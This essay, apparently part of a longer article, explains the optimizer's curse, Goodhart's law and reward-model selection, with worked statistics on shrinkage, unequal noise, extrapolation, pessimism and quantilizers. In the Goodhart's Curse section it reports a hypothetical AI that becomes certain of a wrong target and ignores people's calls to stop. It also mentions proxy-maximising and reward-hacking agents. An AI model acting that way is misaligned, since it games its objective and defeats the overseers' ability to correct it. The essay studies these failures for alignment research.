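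*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019), a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a failure this mild isn't Goodhart's law. Both common wordings of the law describe a breakdown, in which a measure stops being good or a regularity collapses. If average basketball ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest people, then height is an imperfect measure of ability but gets no worse when the coach uses it. The reply would reserve the law's name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

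Manheim and Garrabrant's definition supports the objection. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. In their regressional model, the regression line is the same at every score, so that relationship does not collapse, but the gap between the score and the expected true value grows as the score rises. They also acknowledge that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed. Manheim answered the reply by pointing to the paper's clearer account of the tails coming apart, but this doesn't settle whether the name fits.

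However, the correlation does fall, as the reply briefly acknowledges. With T and S both 1, it is 0.71 among all answers, 0.30 among those with the top 1% of scores, and 0.19 among the top one in a million. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use this correlation to test whether a measure is still good. They prove that with normal noise the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

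The correlation falls because the selected answers have similar scores. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.44 in the top 1%, compared with 1.41 among all answers. At any given score, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the small differences in score among the selected answers are a poor guide to which is best. The average true value still rises with stronger selection, from 1.88 in the top 1% to 3.50 in the top one in a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for cases like this, in which the correlation vanishes while the expected goal rises without limit.

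The dispute depends on what the measure is for. Selection makes it worse at ranking the finalists, but one can still use the same formula to estimate the expected quality of an answer from its score, with the same typical error.

Some authors now use "regressional" for a different effect. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, and gives the example of an AI agent that makes code fast but unmaintainable. Because pushing harder on speed damages the code, this example would be closer to extremal failure under Garrabrant's definition, and choosing the fastest code would be a mistake.

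### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law in the essay *Goodhart's Curse*. If people try to give a powerful AI their values but instead give it a slightly wrong proxy, searching for the highest proxy value will tend to find the places where the proxy most exceeds the real values. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, and a more capable AI will find errors that a weaker one would miss because it searches more possibilities.

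Smith and Winkler's correction may not help, according to the essay, because it requires the right prior and noise variances, and a search over a very large space would find the options for which these are wrong. An alternative is to have the AI treat its current score as an uncertain estimate and keep learning. The essay distinguishes this estimate from the formal target the AI is learning about, and both from what people really value. More evidence brings the estimate closer to the target but doesn't correct a target that was wrong from the start.

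In the essay's example, the programmers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, under the definition it was given, people should receive heroin. Because it is now certain about its target, it no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence.

The danger arises only if some options have a high proxy value but a low true value and the search reaches them. The normal model with independent, equal noise doesn't produce such options. The essay acknowledges that when two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other, and that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. Its clearest example of harm is an AI that learned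 to maximize smiles as a proxy for happiness and fills the world with microscopic smiling faces. This is an extremal failure, because the link between smiles and happiness held only among people.

Some writers on alignment argue that any method of choosing by an observable proxy will fail if the optimization is strong enough. Critics of that view imagine an AI that can only compare two options by its proxy. It never forecasts how good an option will be, so no outcome can fall short of its forecast, and the optimizer's curse in Smith and Winkler's sense does not apply to it. If it ranks options the same way as an AI that does make forecasts, the two will act identically. Any harm they do must then come from how the proxy ranks the options, and correcting the forecasts without changing the ranking would not prevent it.

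## When unequal uncertainty changes which action is best

A developer who wants the best of 16 answers and gets it is no worse off if that answer's score was too high. On this view, the optimizer's curse biases forecasts but doesn't affect choices, and Garrabrant's advice to take the option with the highest proxy value is sound. The advice would also be sound for the AI that only compares options without making forecasts, because its top-ranked option would still be the best bet.

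Whether that is true depends on how reliable the different scores are.

### When the order stays the same

Suppose that every action has the same prior mean m, the same variance of true values T and the same noise variance S. The shrinkage factor k = T/(T + S) is then the same for all of them. Two actions that score v₁ and v₂ have posterior means of m + k(v₁ − m) and m + k(v₂ − m). Subtracting one from the other gives

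difference in posterior means = k × (v₁ − v₂)

Since k is positive, an action with a higher score also has a higher posterior mean. For example, with m = 0 and k = 0.5, scores of 3.0, 2.0 and −1.0 become posterior means of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean is the best rule on average, so choosing the action with the highest score is also best here.

The chooser doesn't need to know k to pick the right action. Someone who thinks the scores are far more reliable than they are will make bad forecasts but still choose correctly. The argument also doesn't depend on normal distributions, as long as expected true value rises with the score along the same curve for every action.

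### How unequal noise reverses the order

A reward model is probably less reliable for some answers than for others, such as answers unlike anything in its training data. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Answer A scores 2.0 with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and answer B scores 3.0 with noise of standard deviation 2.

A's factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its posterior mean is 1.6. B's factor is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its posterior mean is 0.6. The chooser should take A, even though B's score is one point higher. The probability that A is the better answer is 84%.

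In general, if A and B have the same prior mean m and both score above it, A is the better choice despite its lower score when

A's factor / B's factor > (B's score − m) / (A's score − m)

Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 1.5. The table gives the score that B would need to match A.

| Standard deviation of B's noise | B's factor | Score B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
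| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 16.0 |

An AI that only compares options has the same problem. If it compares raw scores, it picks B and gets 1.0 less on average than if it compared posterior means.

Shrinkage pulls scores toward the prior mean, raising low scores and lowering high ones, rather than simply penalizing uncertainty. If A scored −2.0 and B scored −3.0, their posterior means would be −1.6 and −0.6, and B would be the better choice. A noisy score is weak evidence of an answer's quality, whether the score is good or bad. In practice a chooser mostly looks at the highest-scoring options, where the correction always works against the noisier one.

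Comparing many answers makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 15 precise answers with A's noise and 15 noisy answers with B's, all from the same prior. The highest score among the precise answers averages 1.94, and the true value of that answer averages 1.55. Among the noisy answers, the highest score averages 3.88, but the true value of that answer averages 0.78. Choosing the highest raw score selects a noisy answer more than nine times in ten. Discarding all the noisy answers and choosing the highest-scoring precise one would do better, and choosing by posterior mean would do slightly better still.

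A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins inside plus an error, the difference between two rolls of a die. The die for the first box has one side, so its label of 50 is exact. The die for the other nine has 20 sides, and their labels run from 36 to 60. Each of the other nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box marked 60 has five fewer coins than the first box.

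The commenter reasoned informally that the 60 was probably a lucky roll. Estimating the prior from the labels leads to the same choice. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. Dice noise accounts for 66.5 of that variance, leaving about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The shrinkage factor is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, which lowers the estimate for the box marked 60 to 49.4, just under the certain 50. The margin is thin, and nine labels give only a rough estimate of the variance, but by the raw labels the wrong box looks better by ten coins.

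### When the chooser can't tell which scores are noisy

The boxes came with a note of how noisy each label was, but scores often come without this information. Suppose the noise in the scores has standard deviation 0.5 for half of all answers and 3 for the other half, and we can't tell which are which. True values again have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score | Share of such answers with precise scores | Expected true value |
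|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 5 | less than 0.1% | 0.50 |

An answer that scores 2 has a higher expected value than one that scores 4, because precise scores rarely reach 4 and a score that high is probably a noisy one. Above 4, the expected value rises again, but so slowly that an answer would have to score about 7.8 to match one that scores 2.

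Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described this effect in their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that the paper has two models in which most agents have close to average skill. In one, agents try something repeatedly, and each success makes the next more likely. In the other, random noise is added to performance. When either kind of luck is strong enough, the highest performers have less skill on average than those somewhat below them.

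This is only partly because, as Oikofuge argues, moderately skilled people are so much more common than brilliant ones that the lucky ones among them crowd the top. The same crowding happens with equal, normally distributed noise, yet expected skill still rises with performance there. The other reason is that some agents' results depend on luck much more than others'. Someone who succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each try, will succeed 20 times out of 20 only about 1% of the time. Someone of average skill whose first result simply repeats itself will do so half the time, so a perfect record is a sign that the first success led to the later ones.

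Whether dependence on luck varies this much is an empirical question. Such a large difference seems plausible between two job applicants if one has ten years of relevant work to show and the other has taken a single short test. It is less plausible between players of the same game under the same rules.

In 2023, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol looked for the pattern in Swedish records. They compared tens of thousands of men's scores on a cognitive test taken for military service with their earnings around the age of forty. According to Oikofuge, average test scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This fits the models but does not prove them, since family connections could produce the same plateau, and high earners may have talents that the test did not measure.

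Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated the effect over repeated rounds of selection. Each of 50 firms had a skill of 0 or 1, and its performance was its skill plus a noise term that never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. With normally distributed noise, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With noise from a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces many extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back nearly to its starting value of 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

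A t-distribution results when normal noise has a spread that itself varies at random, so this is another case of unequal noise that nobody can see. By Bayes' rule, a firm whose performance is 1.6 has a 72% probability of being skilled, while one whose performance is 20 has a probability of only 53%, because an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19.

When Denrell and colleagues drew new noise for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because no firm could survive for long on one lucky draw. A trained reward model is more like the first version, since it normally makes the same error every time it scores the same answer.

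The problem gets worse if candidates can choose how noisy their signals are. In *Too Good To Be True?*, Espinosa and Ray (2022) analysed a principal, such as an employer, who sees a noisy signal of an agent's quality and decides whether to keep the agent. The agent knows its own quality and can alter the noise, perhaps at a cost. In equilibrium the principal keeps only agents whose signals fall in an intermediate range, and dismisses those with very high or very low signals. Very high signals are suspicious because poor agents gain the most from noise, since an accurate signal would reveal their quality.

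### Outside options, different priors and budgets

The correction can change a decision even if all the candidates are equally noisy, as long as another option is available. Suppose T and S are both 1, the prior mean is 0, and the highest-scoring candidate scores 1.6, so its posterior mean is 0.8. If the developer already has an answer that experts have checked and found to be worth 1.0, the new answer is the worse choice despite its higher score. The checked answer is an extreme case of unequal noise, because its noise is zero and its factor is 1.

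The new answer is worth taking only if it scores above 2.0. Someone who goes by raw scores will accept anything above 1.0, and so makes a mistake whenever the top score falls between 1.0 and 2.0. With four candidates, this happens 39% of the time.

The outside option is often to do nothing. Suppose a company's proposed changes tend to make its product slightly worse, with a prior mean of −0.5, and T and S are again 1. A change that measures 0.4 better than the current product has a posterior mean of −0.05, so the company should leave the product alone.

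Classes of actions can also have different priors. If one language model writes answers that average 1.0 and another writes answers that average 0, with T and S both 1 for each model, then a score of 1.4 for the first model's answer implies an expected value of 1.2, while a score of 2.0 for the second model's answer implies only 1.0. Differences in the spread of true values matter as much as differences in the mean. B lost to A because the standard deviation of its noise was twice that of the true values. If B came from a class in which true values had a standard deviation of 4, its factor would be 0.8 and its posterior mean 2.4, and it would win. People who favour speculative projects can therefore accept the argument and still defend their choice, as long as they have reason to think that such projects vary more in true value.

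Decisions about spending depend on the size of the expected gain, which a ranking alone does not supply. With T and S both 1, going from four candidate answers to 64 raises the average winning score by 1.85 but the winner's average true value by only 0.93. If the extra computing time costs the equivalent of 1.2 points of quality, the raw scores make it look worthwhile when it is not. An AI that could only compare answers could not tell whether the extra computing time was worth buying, unless someone asked it to compare the two options with their costs included.

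Money for further checks should often go to an option the chooser would not currently pick. In the example with A and B, learning B's exact value before choosing would improve the result by about 0.06 on average, because B might turn out to be excellent. Learning A's exact value would improve it by only 0.002. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out this difference between searching and deciding. Some search methods favour uncertain options when picking what to examine next, but favouring an option for its uncertainty is a mistake in the final choice.

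### Errors that several actions share

So far, each action's noise has been independent. An error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it can change the choice between the top-ranked action and an outside option of known value. If a reward model overrates everything it scores by 0.5, a developer who compares its scores with the known values of checked answers will replace some of those answers with worse ones.

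Errors shared by only one class of actions are harder to deal with. Suppose B belongs to a class of 15 unusual answers. The noise variance is still 4, but 3.75 of it comes from a single error shared by the whole class, and 0.25 is specific to each answer. The reward model then ranks answers within the class quite reliably, but it may score the whole class far too high or too low compared with ordinary answers like A.

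The other 14 scores now help estimate B's value. If the class averages 0, the shared error is probably small, and B's score of 3.0 implies an expected value of 2.4, which is better than A's 1.6. If the class averages 2.0, most of that is probably shared error, and B's expected value is about 0.8. With independent noise, B's expected value was 0.6 regardless of the other scores.

This inference assumes that unusual answers are no better on average than ordinary ones. Without that assumption, a class average of 2.0 could just as well mean that the unusual answers are good. We can't tell which explanation is right from this reward model's scores, however many we collect, so somebody has to check a few of the answers.

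### Whether anyone knows the priors

All these corrections require a prior and a noise variance for each action. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward", but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that it usually isn't available. Its writer had been the main person responsible for cost-effectiveness models at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has.

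Coverage Critic concedes that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of how the same projects turned out. Few charities have such records, and none exist for new kinds of projects, so people invent numbers. For example, when asked for the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) within a lifetime, the writer first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. The essay argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", so treating all outcomes as equally likely is no better as a general rule.

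The essay also disagrees with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who wanted to adjust estimates using a prior drawn from intuition and thought a formal calculation would rarely be reasonable. It argues that the calculation would be easy if Karnofsky really had a prior. It also argues that he is describing ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

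Readers who disagreed pointed out that giving up on priors doesn't remove the problem. Going by raw scores amounts to assuming that every score should be shrunk by the same factor, which is wrong for A and B. Intuition has errors too, and picking the project that feels best selects for them. The same is true of the essay's suggestion to favour projects that look good under several models, since the number of favourable models is also a noisy score. The suggestion still has merit, because averaging two equally noisy models with independent errors halves the noise variance, though the gain is smaller if the models share assumptions. Coverage Critic gives the example of mosquito nets, which are supported by randomized trials, national malaria trends, and separate evidence that the insecticide kills mosquitoes and that fewer bites mean less disease.

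GiveWell responded that it had looked for a way to adjust its models for the optimizer's curse and found nothing promising, but it does discount uncertain evidence case by case. For example, the argument for treating children for parasitic worms depends on follow-ups to a single study. The follow-ups found surprisingly large gains in adult income, and GiveWell multiplies the estimated gain by 0.13. If we treat 0.13 as a shrinkage factor with a prior mean of zero, it implies that the noise variance is nearly seven times the variance of true effects. Nobody measured that ratio, but a rough judgment like this is surely closer to the truth than a factor of 1, which would mean no discount.

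How much the missing numbers matter depends on the decision. Often a chooser only needs to know whether they are above or below a threshold. If we change one assumption at a time in the example with A and B, A remains the better choice unless true values have a standard deviation above 2.7 instead of 1, B's noise has a standard deviation below 0.94 instead of 2, or B's class has a prior mean above 1.25 instead of 0. A chooser could have only rough estimates of all three and still be confident in A. The choice between the answer that scored 1.6 and the outside option, a sure 1.0, is closer. The answer is worse if its noise has a standard deviation of 1 but better if the standard deviation is below 0.77, and few people could tell those apart by intuition.

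For speculative causes, where honest guesses differ by a factor of a hundred, the plausible range will often contain the threshold. Coverage Critic is right that the formula cannot settle the choice in those cases. Developers of reward models are in a better position for ordinary answers. They can have people check a sample carefully, compare the results with the scores, and measure the noise separately for short and long answers or for different subjects. This gives them the records of estimates and outcomes called for in the essay. They have no such records for answers unlike any that people have checked, and the scores for those answers are also likely to be the noisiest.

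## Why a fitted curve is more reliable near its training data

Alignment researchers have discussed a simple case of the optimizer's curse in which people rate several courses of action, a developer fits a curve to the ratings, and an AI takes the action at the curve's highest point. That action will probably turn out worse than the curve predicts. It would still be the best bet if all the predictions were equally noisy. One argument from this discussion is that a fitted curve's predictions are less reliable far from the training data, because many curves fit the data about equally well, and they agree near the data points but diverge further away. Predictions far from the data should therefore be shrunk more. On this view, correcting for the curse means staying close to the training data.

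The reader accepted the reply, but whether it is right depends on what one assumes about the distant points. If it is right, the optimizer's curse alone gives developers a reason to limit drift.

### A line through three points

Suppose people rate an action at three settings of a dial, x = −1, 0 and 1, and each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The developer fits a straight line by least squares. The line's height at x = 0 is the average of the three ratings, so its variance is 1/3. The slope is half the difference between the ratings at 1 and −1. That difference has variance 2, and halving it gives a variance of 1/2. The two errors are independent, and an error in the slope grows in proportion to x, so

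variance of the prediction at x = 1/3 + x²/2

The standard deviation is 0.9 at x = 1 and 3.6 at x = 5.

Now suppose that the fitted line is y = x and that the dial goes up to 5. A chooser who trusts the line picks x = 5 and expects a value of 5. A chooser who shrinks each prediction separately, using a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, gets

corrected prediction = x / (1 + 1/3 + x²/2)

| x | Raw prediction | Variance of the prediction | Shrinkage factor | Corrected prediction |
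|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 4.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 12.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The corrected prediction peaks at x = √(8/3), or about 1.63, a little beyond the last data point. The choice would be the same if the dial went up to 100, because the variance grows with the square of x while the uncorrected prediction grows in proportion to x. Unequal noise can cause this kind of reversal, and here the noise is unequal only because the developer fitted a line.

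### What the prior assumes about distant points

However, the variance formula assumes that the true values lie on a straight line, which conflicts with the prior's assumption that the true value has a variance of 1 at every x. If a line's slope is uncertain, its height must be more uncertain far from the center than near it.

A consistent chooser could put the prior on whole lines instead. Suppose the true height at x = 0 and the true slope each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The true value at x then has a prior variance of 1 + x², which is 26 at x = 5. The fitted slope of 1 has a noise variance of 1/2, so it shrinks to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The corrected predictions form the line 2x/3, which is still highest at x = 5.

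The correction lowers the forecast at x = 5 from 5 to 3.33 but does not change the choice. The prediction there is far noisier than the others, but the true values are also far more spread out, which offsets the noise. Given the data, the slope has an 88% probability of being positive, and x = 5 is the best setting whenever it is. Choosing x = 1.63 would yield 1.09 on average instead of 3.33.

For the advice to stay close to hold, the ratings have to become less informative about other settings as the distance grows. A Gaussian process can express this. It is a prior over whole functions, under which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance between the values at two points, and it usually makes nearby points more strongly correlated than distant ones. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives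 the posterior mean and variance for measurements without noise. With noise of variance S, they become

posterior mean at x = m + kᵀ(K + S·I)⁻¹(y − m)

posterior variance at x = v − kᵀ(K + S·I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of ratings, m is the prior mean and v is the prior variance. K is the matrix of covariances among the rated points, k is the vector of covariances between x and each rated point, and I is the identity matrix. If x is the only rated point, the first formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage by the factor v/(v + S). If x is so far from the rated points that its covariances with them are close to zero, the posterior mean is close to m and the posterior variance is close to v.

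In this example, the ratings at the three points are −1, 0 and 1. The prior has mean 0, variance 1, and covariance exp(−d²/2) between points a distance d apart. The posterior mean peaks at 0.48, at x = 1.2, then falls to 0.07 by x = 3 and practically zero at x = 5. The posterior variance is 0.50 at the peak and almost exactly 1 at x = 5. Choosing the point with the highest posterior mean therefore keeps the choice near the data.

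That result depends on the prior's kernel and its mean. The prior over straight lines is also a Gaussian process, but its kernel, 1 + x·x′, keeps distant points strongly correlated with the data. If the prior mean were 2 instead of 0, all three ratings would fall below it, and the chooser would pick x = 5 because the expected rating there would be closer to 2. Staying close makes sense when the data carry little information about distant options and those options are, on average, worse than the best ones near the data. Both conditions seem plausible for a language model, since most text that looks nothing like a normal answer is a bad answer.

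### How neural networks extrapolate

A trained reward model outputs one number without doing any of these calculations, so it matters whether that number behaves more like the fitted line or the Gaussian process.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studied simple networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Outside the range of the training data, these networks' predictions almost immediately become linear along any direction from the origin. A score that was rising at the edge of the data can therefore keep rising indefinitely. Many language models use a smoother unit called GELU, which flattens out on one side. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which the predictions of a network of GELU units still diverged on both sides.

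Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in networks with complex inputs such as images and text. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, including rotated digits and sketches of objects. The less familiar the inputs were, the closer the predictions moved to a constant, which was often near the best single guess possible without seeing the input. This appears to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output.

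Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a classifier cautious. The network predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back to its best constant prediction will abstain.

If a reward model's scores fell back to an average value in the same way, strange answers would rarely be selected. But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. If 999 strange answers receive average scores and one receives a very high score by mistake, the optimizer will select that one. Training on comparisons also fixes only the differences between scores, so it does not determine the value they would fall back to.

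A single network also gives no posterior variance, so developers usually estimate it by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. This method has had mixed success with language models.

### Posterior means and pessimistic scores

Developers who have estimated the uncertainty in a score often subtract a multiple of it from the score. The resulting pessimistic score differs from a posterior mean because shrinkage can raise a low score, while the penalty lowers every score. If all options are equally uncertain, the penalty doesn't change their ranking.

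Given the three ratings and the prior over whole lines, the true value at x has a mean of 2x/3 and a standard deviation of √(1/4 + x²/3). Choosing the x with the highest mean minus one standard deviation still gives x = 5, while subtracting two standard deviations gives x = 0.61. This more cautious choice has an expected value of 0.41 instead of 3.33, but its bad outcomes are milder. The value two standard deviations below the mean is −0.8 at x = 0.61 and −2.5 at x = 5. The cautious choice is still more likely to turn out worse than zero (25% against 13%), because its expected value is so close to zero.

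Pessimism therefore lowers the average result when the prior is right. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues proved this in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) for systems that learn from logs of past choices, such as programs that choose advertisements. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) simulated such a system and found that choosing by posterior mean did better than pessimism.

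The proof covers only the average over many problems drawn from the prior. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) points out that a Bayesian method doesn't require its designer to construct a penalty, but it gives up worst-case protection. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes its pessimism as shifting probability towards models of the world in which the chosen behavior does badly. A developer who suspects that the prior is too optimistic might choose to do this.

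Even in the worst case, though, pessimism has no clear advantage. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, considered a chooser with a fixed set of measurements, where option i has nᵢ of them. The chooser takes the option with the highest value of

average measurement + α/√nᵢ

A rule with a negative α is pessimistic, one with α = 0 uses the averages unadjusted, and one with a positive α is optimistic. Across a broad range of α, the worst case of every such rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The best option may have few measurements, and then no rule can reliably identify it. Xiao and colleagues also proved that any rule optimal for one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best rule on some other problem.

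Whether a pessimistic or an optimistic rule does better depends on which options the data cover. If the well-measured options include a good one, a pessimistic chooser will find it, while an optimistic chooser may choose a bad option that nobody has tried. If only bad options have many measurements, the optimist does better, because the pessimist chooses among those bad options. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two rules when a random subset of the options is well measured. When one of two options is well measured, each rule is equally likely to have the better guarantee. When five of ten are well measured, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 99.6% of the time, because optimism does better only if those five are the worst five.

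This favors pessimism for reward models, whose training answers usually come from a language model that already writes many good ones. But this reason is weaker than the proofs for pessimism might suggest. Xiao and colleagues could show that pessimism is optimal only under a criterion that makes allowance for problems where the best option's value is hard to estimate.

### When uncertain points are worth trying

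The advice changes if the chooser can test an option before committing to it. Under the Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0, choosing x = 5 outright would give up 0.48 on average compared with x = 1.2. But suppose the developer can first learn the exact value at x = 5. It has a 32% chance of being above 0.48, and if it is lower, the developer can still choose x = 1.2. The average gain from the test is

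expected improvement = Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the option's posterior mean minus the fallback's value, σ is the option's posterior standard deviation, φ is the bell curve, and Φ is the probability that a draw from it falls below a given point. With Δ = −0.48 and σ = 1, the gain is 0.20.

The gain from testing a point increases with σ, so a good testing plan prioritizes uncertain points. Frazier explains how engineers use this rule to choose the next experiment when each one takes hours. The final choice should still be based on the posterior mean. Similarly, a developer should send some strange, high-scoring answers to human judges and add the judgments to the training data, but should not send those answers to users untested. This reasoning does not apply to actions that could cause irreversible harm, because the trial itself could cause that harm.

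### Quantilizers

Pessimistic scores and posterior means both depend on an estimate of uncertainty, which may be wrong. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that doesn't need one, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer picks a base distribution of actions that seem safe, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. A q-quantilizer sorts these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

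A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely as it is when people act normally, and it never takes any other action. Each action's contribution to the expected harm can therefore grow at most tenfold, and so can the total. If people acting normally would cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer will cause one at most once in 1,000, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

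Best-of-N sampling also makes no answer more than N times as likely, because the density of the winner's rank, N·u^(N−1), never exceeds N. With the same tenfold limit, and if scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer's choices average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. This agrees with Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among rules with the same bound on harm.

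Even with the bound on harm, scores still overestimate true values. If true values and noise both have variance 1, the top tenth of answers have an average score of 2.48 and an average true value of 1.24. This overestimate of 1.24 is about the same as for the best of 16 answers.

A quantilizer cannot do much better than its base distribution without weakening the bound on harm. To average four standard deviations above the mean, it would need a q of about 1 in 12,000, and the bound would then allow up to 12,000 times the base distribution's harm. Solving a problem that people almost never solve would require an even smaller q.

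*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee also holds only if the score leaves out no benefits and any harms it leaves out are rare or mild under the base distribution. The argument is that designers may forget to list some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the score could also leave out benefits, a large hidden benefit in ordinary actions could cancel a large hidden harm in the average, and the top tenth might contain only the harm.

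Repeated use also weakens the bound. Ten decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence, but the factor stays at ten if each decision causes its own separate harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and generalizes this separate-harm case. MIRI also notes that a quantilizer's safety depends heavily on the base distribution. For example, a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a dangerous maximizer only if doing so is very unusual under that distribution.

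### Models that are accurate, stable and wrong

The formula 1/3 + x²/2 measures only the uncertainty from noisy ratings. If the true curve is not a line, the fitted line can be badly wrong at a distant point even when the formula gives a small variance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example of such an error with no noise and unlimited data, and uses "winner's curse" for the overestimate in general, including errors of this kind.

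In the example, a treatment has a strength t between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum just below t = 1, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the maximum is 1 and occurs at t = 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variance in outcomes. The optimizer picks t = 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the true benefit is 0.

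The usual checks do not reveal the problem, because the line is highly accurate on new data from the same source and refitting it on other samples gives the same line. Analysts often choose an action with a model trained on one half of the data and forecast its value with a model trained on the other half. This sample splitting works if the models' errors are independent noise that averages zero, because the second model is then unlikely to repeat the errors that favored the chosen action. Here both models make the same error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal failure, and shrinkage based on the noise in the data would not correct it.

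A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Flexible models need regularization, a penalty on complexity that keeps them from fitting noise, and Bastani and colleagues showed that this penalty can cause the same problem. Their second example has two cities, A and B, and one measured trait, x, which averages zero among refugees. A refugee's outcome is b·x in either city, where b is a positive constant, so moving people between cities doesn't change their outcomes. In the past, almost everyone went to B.

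The analyst's model has one coefficient for the trait in both cities and an extra one that applies only in B. Since nearly all the data come from B, accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of the two coefficients, which should be b. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the squares of the coefficients. It therefore splits b equally between the two coefficients, because (b/2)² + (b/2)² is smaller than b². The model then predicts b·x in B and only half of that in A. For someone with x = −2 and b = 1, it predicts −2 in B and −1 in A, but the true value is −2 in both. The optimizer assigns everyone with a negative x to A and predicts an average gain of 0.20·b, when the true gain is zero.

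A second model trained on separate data would split the coefficient in the same way and show the same false gain. Bastani and colleagues proved that if placements in A become rarer at a suitable rate as the dataset grows, the false gain can persist even as the model's error on ordinary data shrinks to zero.

This overestimate is consistent with the theorem that posterior means have no overestimate on average. Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a normal prior on the coefficients, but the theorem averages over all the problems possible under that prior. Suppose the trait had no effect in A and an effect of b·x in B. The data would look almost the same, ridge regression would split the coefficient in the same way, and the forecast gain would be too small by 0.20·b. The two errors cancel if both cases are equally common, but an analyst who faces only the first case will overestimate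 the gain every time.

### The refugee-matching dispute

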